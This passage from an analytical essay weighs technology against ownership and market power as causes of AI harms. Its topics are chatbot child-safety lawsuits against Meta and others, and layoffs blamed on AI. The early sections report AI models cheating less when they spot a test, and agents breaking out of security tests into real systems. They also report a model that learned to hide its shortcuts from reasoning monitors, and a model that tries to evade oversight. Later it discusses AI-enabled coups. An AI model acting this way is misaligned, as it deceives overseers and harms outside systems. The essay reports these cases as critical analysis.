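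The ranges are too wide for any particular rate to be a fixed property of AI. Developers' choices evidently make a large difference, and some of those choices may be commercial. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests of AI models give no credit for answering "I don't know". A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so a developer that wants to top the rankings has a reason to let it guess.

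Low scores for cheating may also make some models look more honest than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, and it took one in 34% of attempts. After peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The result is tentative and comes from one situation. But if a model cheats less when it sees signs of a test, a published ranking will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

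More serious failures have also occurred at several companies. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their test. The four companies have quite different owners, and none wanted this to happen. But each decided how securely to isolate its tests, and a company in a hurry might do that badly.

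### A penalty with the wrong effect

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

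*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, undisclosed shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts the model originally took.

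In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of its shortcuts remained about as common as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Of the evidence here, this case supports the technology explanation most clearly. Nobody at Google wanted a model that did not disclose its shortcuts, and it is hard to see how different shareholders or fewer rivals would have changed the effect of the penalty. A charity that made the same mistake would presumably get the same result. However, the run was small and did not lead to a released product. Google can also avoid repeating the mistake, and it now deliberately does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But that does not fix the original problem, because the model took shortcuts from the start and did not mention about one in nine of them.

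### How much developers can fix

Developers have had some success in reducing these faults. OpenAI reported that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its Sol model. Google researchers found in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, strongly influences how safely Gemini behaves. If a company can halve a fault by training its model differently, it is partly responsible for how much of that fault remains.

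But OpenAI conceded at Astra's launch that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

Parikh's results show that a fix for a model's tendency to agree with users can be partial. Recent models are less likely than older ones to agree when a user names an option and adds "right?" GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with that wording than with a neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But changing that one word can bring the agreement back. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often than normal when the user ended with "right?" and 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?" Developers may have trained out the response to one familiar wording without removing the underlying tendency, though Parikh could not establish why the models changed.

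The evidence suggests that these faults appear in nearly every model because of the technology, and that developers' choices account for much of their size.

### Harm without a large company

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Removing Zuckerberg's extra votes or breaking up Google would do little to stop these attackers, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

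Large companies still matter, since Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba and others trained many of the best open models and chose to release them. But a release is hard to undo, so a new owner who regretted it could only withhold future models.

The NCSC also blamed neglect that predates AI, and none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had warned earlier that month that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on an unprecedented scale. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC complained that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. When attackers were few and slow, a hospital or manufacturer could often put off updating its software for ten years without serious harm. Such delay is also a failure of governance,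 but mostly at organisations that have never built an AI model.

Small operators can run websites that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The operators were obscure companies and individuals, and sites like these often run on open-weight image models. People could already fake such pictures with editing software, but it took time and skill. Now a stranger can do it in seconds for a few dollars. AI, rather than the older tools, accounts for most of the growth in this kind of abuse.

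Even these operators depend on larger companies. In 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 of the sites and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. The revenue must have been trivial for Amazon and Google, so neglect is a likelier explanation than greed. Harm from neglect fits Hicks's idea of the monopolist's quiet life, although Cloudflare also served these sites and has no comparable monopoly.

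### Acemoglu's objection

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks people who worry about how AI systems behave are worrying about the wrong thing. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024), he argued that any technology can serve good or bad ends, so what ultimately matters is who controls it, what they want and which regulations bind them. No amount of research on car safety would have prevented a man from using a car as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017.

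Acemoglu's main argument is a thought experiment in which AI first becomes superintelligent and able to act on its own in 2040. In 2039 it would already be extremely capable but still controlled by people, whom Acemoglu calls Corporation X. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy, it could do so a year before any AI could rebel. It might also do so by accident, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to function. Safeguards inside the model would not help, because Corporation X could ignore them. A second company would not help either, because competition might make both more ruthless.

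He also thought AI was highly unlikely to be on the way to superintelligence. That judgement looks dated, but the argument does not depend on it, because if powerful AI is closer than he believed, so is Corporation X.

A more serious problem is the assumption that people keep control of AI until some date and then lose it. OpenAI was in charge of its agents in every sense that matters to Acemoglu, and they still broke into another company's systems. A company may lose control of AI in one task after another while remaining in charge of everything else. During that time, a well-meaning owner with an unreliable model and a malicious owner with a reliable one would both be dangerous. Research that makes models more obedient reduces the danger from unreliable AI, but it also makes the models more useful to malicious owners.

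### When leaders need fewer people

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that competitive pressure and corporate indifference amplify the risks from AI. AI may in turn make concentrated control more dangerous than before.

Even a leader whom nobody can remove usually needs other people's help. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Page and Brin held a majority of the shareholder votes, but they still needed engineers to do the work. If AI agents had been able to do it, the protest would have put less pressure on the company.

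Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and many coups have failed because too few would cooperate. Advanced AI could do much of that work. Davidson and his co-authors worried about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built in, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models. The leader might be a head of state or the head of an AI company.

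A simple calculation shows how the two causes interact. Suppose a harmful plan needs 100 people, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The plan's chance of going ahead is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

If AI replaces 90 of those people, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Suppose some leaders answer to a board that would stop such a plan four times out of five.

| | Plan needs 100 people | Plan needs 10 people and AI |
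|---|---|---|
| A board can remove the leader | 0.1% | 12% |
| Nobody can remove the leader | 0.6% | 60% |

A leader's job security adds only half a percentage point to the risk when the plan needs 100 people, but 48 points when it needs 10. Using AI to cut the number from 100 to 10 adds about 12 points if the leader can be removed and 59 if the leader is secure. Each cause therefore adds most of its risk when the other is also present. The numbers are invented, and real refusals are messier because employees take courage from one another and a leader can often find someone else to do the job.

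Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route to a similar outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that requires no conspiracy or malice. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, but it has less reason to if most of its revenue comes from a few AI companies, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens. Each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible, and organisations that hold back lose ground to competitors. In this account, technology weakens people's bargaining position and market pressure drives the change, so giving one company's shareholders equal votes would do little to prevent it.

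AI could also spread power more widely. If everyone can download a capable model, no leader has exclusive access to one, although attackers and the operators of abusive websites get it too. Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders, even from the developers' own chief executives. Such a model might be a firmer check than an employee who fears losing a salary. This would require a leader willing to allow the training and outsiders able to confirm that it had worked. Confirming this will be difficult if models behave better when they recognise a test.

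## Child safety on platforms and chatbots under different owners

Harm to children is the best documented harm that people blame on AI, because lawsuits have forced several companies to hand over internal research and messages. The accused companies also have very different owners. Some run recommendation algorithms and others run chatbots. Meta runs both, so its conduct with chatbots can be compared with its conduct with recommendation algorithms.

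### What Meta knew by 2021

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left. According to one slide from 2019, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues studied, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

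A few weeks later Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to the company as a consultant, sent Zuckerberg and other executives the results of a large survey. About 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Béjar later told the US Senate that Zuckerberg never replied.

Teenagers know whether a stranger has propositioned them, but they may be wrong about what is making them unhappy. Researchers disagree about how much of that unhappiness social media causes. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that existing studies did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times, and found that students'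 mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. That average effect is small, though a few students could have been seriously harmed. Facebook had no algorithm ranking what students saw at that time, so AI can hardly have been the cause.

Meta also ran an experiment in which people gave up Facebook for a week. According to plaintiffs' filings that became public in November 2025, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing it. Meta said the method was flawed. It may have been, since people who know they have quit an app may report feeling better because they expect to, but Meta could have followed up the alarming result with a better study.

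### Decisions that reached Zuckerberg

Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery in 2019. According to the states' complaint against Meta, several senior executives wanted to make the ban permanent, including Margaret Gould Stewart, who led work on responsible design. Zuckerberg overruled them in April 2020, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but thought it was wrong given the risks. In 2026 Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury that he had been reluctant to restrict what people could express, and that Instagram did not make or recommend such filters itself.

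In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for more staff to work on users' well-being. Clegg warned that the company was not on track to deal with bullying and compulsive use, among other problems. The states allege that Zuckerberg did not answer for months, and that Clegg then sent a smaller request.

Other decisions seem to have had more to do with growth than with Zuckerberg's opinions. The filings from November 2025 also describe a 2019 recommendation by Meta's researchers to make teenagers' accounts private by default, which would have made it harder for strangers to contact them. The company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million active teenage users a year as a result. That estimate would have worried almost any owner of an advertising business. Meta made new accounts private for under-16s in 2021 and extended the setting to all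 teenagers in 2024.

The filter decision is better evidence for the founder-control explanation. The company's executives had proposed the safeguard, the revenue at stake was probably modest, and one man's view of free expression decided the outcome. A board could have replaced a hired chief executive who made that choice, but Meta's other investors probably would not have asked it to. In May 2026, two months after two juries had found against the company, few of them supported even a report on linking executive pay to child safety.

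### The chatbot rules

Meta lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them as companions. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, told colleagues that he could not defend a product that let adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Reuters reported on their messages after they became public two years later in New Mexico's lawsuit.

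Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of this advice. In February 2024 an employee wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted rules that were looser than staff had proposed and based on choice and "non-censorship". In March another employee wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard" to let parents switch the chatbots off, and that the product's managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

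New Mexico's lawyers concluded that Zuckerberg had driven Meta to reject reasonable safeguards for children. Meta accused them of cherry-picking and pointed to his instructions about explicit content. Both accounts can be true, since he could have banned explicit conversations and still refused an off switch. In these messages, other people report what Zuckerberg wanted, so the messages are weaker evidence than his own written reasons for the filter decision.

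In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

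Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved those rules. Zuckerberg's voting control does not fully explain why so many people approved them. Fear of competitors may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg pressed for more engaging chatbots, complaining to staff that Meta had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. It also called the newspaper's tests of sexual role-play contrived, and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to minors over a month.

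Meta stopped teenagers from talking to its AI characters in January 2026, 22 months after the message about the off switch, while it worked on a version with parental controls. Private accounts had taken even longer. With both the old technology and the new one, Meta's staff identified a safeguard and the company adopted it years later, under outside pressure. This is some of the better evidence for the strong version of the governance explanation, at least for Meta. But AI did add a new way for the same habits to hurt someone, because a chatbot can flirt with a child, which Instagram's ranking algorithm could not do.

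### What the courts found

A New Mexico jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August, after a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million to help repair the damage. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) describes an accompanying five-year order that includes monthly limits on teenagers' use and safeguards for AI chatbots. Biedscheid compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls, with schools, hospitals and the police bearing some of the cost (what economists would call an externality). Meta said it would appeal.

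In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Lecher (2026), in *Meta to pay $17 billion — and limit 'likes' for teens*, notes that the jury found both Meta and Google liable. It awarded $6 million in total and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The jury found that the two companies' negligence harmed one person, and other juries could decide differently about other people.

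The largest case, which the states brought against Meta in 2023, never reached a verdict. They alleged that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. According to Newsfirst's *Meta Reaches $16.68 BN Settlement In US* (2026), 29 states alleged that Meta had used the children's data to train machine learning and generative AI models. Meta argued that it could not have misled anyone about addiction because psychiatrists do not recognise "social media addiction" as a condition.

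Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case in June 2026, ruling that a jury would have to resolve the disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users. She also ruled that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied. The trial began on 18 August. According to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Béjar testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety and measured its products by how often and how long people used them. Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing eight days after the trial opened, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

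Published totals for the settlement differ mainly because some include Texas, which made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds the two amounts to reach roughly $18 billion. The Texas deal accounts for at least two thirds of the gap between $17.1 billion and the maximum of $18.59 billion in Meta's financial filing. Neither Meta's announcement nor California's itemises the remainder, which is less than $500 million. The guaranteed part of the settlement is about $12.1 billion without Texas and $12.7 billion with it.

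Meta had warned that four of the states alone were seeking up to $1.4 trillion, while the states themselves had suggested a figure closer to $200 billion. The 47 states settled for less than a tenth of the lower figure. They got changes to the products within months without risking a loss at trial or on appeal, and Meta avoided a small chance of a ruinous penalty. New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the agreement, and individuals and school districts can still sue.

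The settlement's terms apply to everyone under 18 in the participating states. Meta must limit them to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, block most use between midnight and 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block. Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta's recommendation algorithm does not personalise. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who object that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place and relies too much on parents. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding.

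### The same harm under other owners

The Los Angeles verdict suggests that Meta is not a special case. Other companies have faced similar accusations, although some of the evidence against them is much weaker.

Alphabet's founders control YouTube, the largest video platform. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that YouTube had promoted itself to toy companies as a leader in reaching young children while telling an advertising firm that it had no users under 13. In 2021 YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. Five years later, Meta agreed to let teenagers turn autoplay off.

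**TikTok.** ByteDance, whose founder Zhang Yiming reportedly held most of the votes, owned TikTok's American business until a group of investors took a majority stake in January 2026. In 2024, National Public Radio published internal TikTok documents that Kentucky had quoted in a lawsuit against the company and failed to redact properly. They showed that TikTok's own researchers had linked compulsive use to anxiety and poorer memory. When the company tested a prompt that appeared after an hour of use, teenagers' average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok released the feature in 2023 anyway, and teenagers could continue past the limit by entering a passcode. The company measured the feature's success partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok said the state had taken outdated documents out of context.

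**Snap.** Snap's founders control the company, but it lacks Meta's market position. New Mexico's lawsuit against Snap cites a 2022 internal email about roughly 10,000 monthly reports of sextortion, in which someone obtains an intimate picture and threatens to share it. In April 2023, Snap gave all its users a chatbot, My AI. Weeks earlier, a Washington Post columnist posing as a 15-year-old had got the chatbot to explain how to hide the smell of alcohol. Snap let parents switch it off in January 2024, at almost the same time that Meta's staff were unsuccessfully asking for the same safeguard.

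The difference between Snap and Meta is hard to explain by founder control alone. Spiegel and Murphy's control of Snap is even more secure than Zuckerberg's control of Meta, but Snap adopted an off switch two years earlier. The founders seem to have had different preferences. Snap also had fewer resources, so the cost of building an off switch is unlikely to explain Meta's delay.

The start-up Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built, partly over safety concerns. Shazeer later complained that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of Character.AI's characters. His mother sued that October.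 The company introduced a separate model for minors within two months but did not end their open-ended conversations until November 2025. By then its founders had returned to Google. Character.AI and Google settled with the family in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

This may be the strongest case against the monopoly explanation. Google, which had a protected business and a reputation to lose, held the product back, while Character.AI, a small company with neither, released it. Character.AI was not earning monopoly profits, and its users could easily have switched to another chatbot. Google did play some part later, when its money and cloud services helped the start-up grow.

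**OpenAI.** In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note, even though OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch the model ahead of Google. OpenAI answered that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, but it conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month after the lawsuit.

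If OpenAI's description is accurate, its chatbot failed to follow the company's rules, whereas Meta's romantic chatbots were following Meta's. Technology therefore explains OpenAI's failure much better than Meta's, although OpenAI chose to release a model whose safeguards weakened in this way. The scale of the problem is also new. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Most of them were presumably in distress for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and a good answer might help them.

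**xAI.** In late December 2025 users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs posted there. Grok published the results as public replies. Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image requests on X to paying users. X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

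The company had reason to expect trouble. In August 2025 The Verge had found that Grok's video tool would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift even when the user had not asked for nudity. CNN reported that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok's image tools in the weeks before the episode, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to alter pictures of clothed women to show them in bikinis. But neither rival had connected its tool to a large social network that would publish the pictures automatically.

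| Company | Control | Market position | Main complaint | Sign that it knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Founder | Very large; monopoly claim failed in court | Compulsive use, sexual contact, romantic chatbots | Surveys by 2021; staff warnings in 2024 | All teenage accounts private in 2024; AI characters withdrawn from teenagers in 2026 |
| YouTube | Founders | Largest video platform | Compulsive use, data collection | Alleged sales pitches about young children | Autoplay off for teenagers in 2021 |
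| TikTok | Founder until 2026, then investors in the US | Strong challenger | Compulsive use | Its own research | Weak time limit in 2023 |
| Snap | Founders | Much smaller | Sextortion, chatbot advice | Internal email in 2022 | Off switch for chatbot nine months after full release |
| Character.AI | Private start-up | Small | Intimate and suicidal conversations | Google's earlier caution | Open-ended chat ended for minors 13 months after lawsuit |
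| OpenAI | Non-profit appoints board | Leading chatbot with strong rivals | Suicidal conversations | Alleged automatic flags | Parental controls one month after lawsuit |
| xAI | Founder | Small in AI, linked to X | Sexualised images | Similar episode in August 2025 | Restrictions after about two weeks |

### How far control and market position explain the differences

Every large social platform in the table had a controlling founder for most of the period, so the platforms alone cannot show what a company without one would have done. Among the chatbot companies, however, a start-up whose founders had left and a company controlled by a non-profit both faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so this kind of harm does not require founder control or a monopoly.

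Twitter offers a comparison with founder-controlled social networks because it had no controlling shareholder before Musk bought it. In 2022 it considered letting users sell adult content. According to The Verge, a team that reviewed the plan warned that Twitter could not reliably detect child sexual abuse material. Executives dropped the plan but did much less to fix the existing detection problem. Under Musk, the network released an image tool on which he wanted fewer restrictions.

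Founder control seems to explain differences in how companies respond better than it explains why the harm exists. Zuckerberg's veto over filters, Musk's dislike of restrictions and Snap's earlier off switch all fit that interpretation. The speed of a response can be misleading, however, because a company that checks a product before release may never need to respond quickly. xAI acted within about two weeks, faster than any other company in the table, but Grok was producing an estimated 190 sexualised images a minute.

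Comparisons of what companies knew are less reliable. Meta looks unusually well informed partly because it did a lot of research and had to hand over much of it in litigation. TikTok's documents became public through a clerical error, Character.AI settled early, and very little internal material from xAI is public. A company that never surveyed teenagers about unwanted sexual advances would have no results that could be used against it in court. Seven companies are also too few to separate the owner's influence from the product's, since chatbots and video feeds carry different risks.

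### A settlement that depends on competitors

About $5.3 billion of Meta's maximum payment is conditional. Meta (2026) told investors that it would owe the money only if YouTube and TikTok each introduced a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block and age checks, and paid a matching amount. Half of the money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Bansal and Hendrix, who cite the settlement itself, include Snap among the competitors that must accept equivalent obligations. Connecticut's attorney general also named Snapchat.

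Some of the safeguards also depend on competitors. If they join, Meta's overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and its commitment to the block and the time limit will last ten years instead of five. The two-hour daily limit across Instagram and Facebook combined will become one hour on each. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day, but one who spends an hour on each app would notice no difference.

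Meta used the market-pressure explanation to justify itself in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". This is plausible, and it matches what happened when TikTok became unavailable in India. It also counts against the idea that Meta's young users have nowhere else to go. A rule for the whole industry would keep a careful company from losing users to less careful competitors, which no change in Meta's share structure could do.

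But Meta had an obvious interest in blaming competition, and it accepted the basic limits without any guarantee that its rivals would follow. Competition may have made Meta reluctant to act alone, but did not prevent it from doing so. Its shares were down only 0.4% in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026). Investors were probably relieved to avoid a larger penalty, so the share price is not a clean measure of what the safeguards will cost, but they evidently did not think that a two-hour daily limit and a midnight block would ruin the business.

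The 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies dealt with the same problem differently. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, explains that the tobacco companies' payments fall if they lose market share to manufacturers that never signed. Meta, by contrast, keeps its $5.3 billion if its rivals stay out, even if it loses no teenagers to them.

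YouTube and TikTok have little reason to volunteer, since joining would cost each of them billions of dollars and reduce the time people spend on their platforms. Meta does not seem to have expected them to join. It planned to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement. At an interest rate of 5%, ten equal annual payments totalling the guaranteed $12.7 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today, so almost none of that expense would cover the conditional part. Any pressure on the rivals will have to come mainly from the states, which are investigating or suing all three. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas expected to take TikTok to trial in the autumn of 2026.

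## Layoffs and price rises blamed on AI

Claims that AI caused a layoff are harder to check than claims in a lawsuit over a chatbot, where someone can read the conversation, because the company may never have given the work to AI. It is also hard to tell whether AI caused a price rise, since sellers found ways to avoid competing long before they had software to help them.

### How many layoffs employers blame on AI

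The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, about 5% of the total. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) that they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, or 21%, in the first 11 months of 2026.

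AI's share of announced job cuts grew partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all cuts announced through November at 692,510, down 41% from the same months of 2025. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made unusually deep cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of cuts attributed to AI would have been 12% of it.

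The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October, which suggests that a few large announcements largely determine the count. Procter & Gamble, for example, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The count therefore includes plans that may take years and may change. It is also small compared with the about 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

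### Other reasons to cut staff

Large technology companies had reasons to cut jobs before generative AI could do much of their employees' work. Meta had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 by September 2022. That November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it cut 11,000 jobs, and Zuckerberg said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. Overhiring did not require founder control, since Amazon, which has no controlling founder, made a similar mistake and announced 18,000 cuts in January 2023.

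At the same time, the US Federal Reserve was raising its main interest rate, from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, which hurts companies that have promised investors years of growth. Many of them cut staff to show a profit sooner.

A newer explanation is that companies are cutting payroll to pay for data centres. Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026, and planned to invest roughly $200 billion in 2026. If each of those employees cost $250,000 a year, the cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the planned investment. That is far too little to fund the construction, but it could make profits look better as the construction costs rise. In that case, people would have lost their jobs because executives chose to spend the money on data centres, even though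 AI had taken over none of their work.

Amazon's explanations for its job cuts varied. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told staff in June 2025 he expected AI to shrink the office workforce. After the October job cuts, he told investors that neither money nor AI was the main reason, at least for now, and that the company had built up too many layers of management.

### What employment records show

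Researchers can avoid relying on companies' explanations by comparing jobs that AI could do with jobs it could not. The best-known study of this kind is by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

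$$\frac{1.10 - 0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economy as a whole showed no sign of job losses. The gap among young workers remained when the researchers excluded technology companies, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed it. Overhiring at technology companies and higher interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. Founder control and monopoly are also unlikely to explain most of it, because they are mainly features of a few large technology companies.

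Education is a more serious rival explanation. Young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, but the gap halved to 9 after the researchers adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be best at the work graduates used to start on. ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey.

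Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used a different national survey and have since extended their analysis to June 2026. They measured how much the share of each occupation's work that AI could do had risen since before chatbots existed. Occupations where this share rose more had no significant change in total employment, but their number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the rise. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average clerical job and an average computing job.

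That decline was concentrated among young people without degrees, and much of it was in office and customer service work. Computing jobs accounted for only 2% of it, although young programmers have received most of the publicity. A general slump in graduate hiring would not produce this pattern. Remote work might explain some of the decline, because it makes beginners harder to train, and adjusting for how common remote work was in each occupation reduced the estimate by a third to a half.

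Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give the best reason for caution about blaming AI. They applied today's measure of AI exposure to older employment records. Since 2021–22, young workers' employment in the most exposed industries has fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. The same relative measure fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession, both before generative AI. Employers may simply stop hiring beginners for this kind of work whenever they become nervous.

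Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier downturns, but this time their employment seems to have held up. The country was also not in a recession. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

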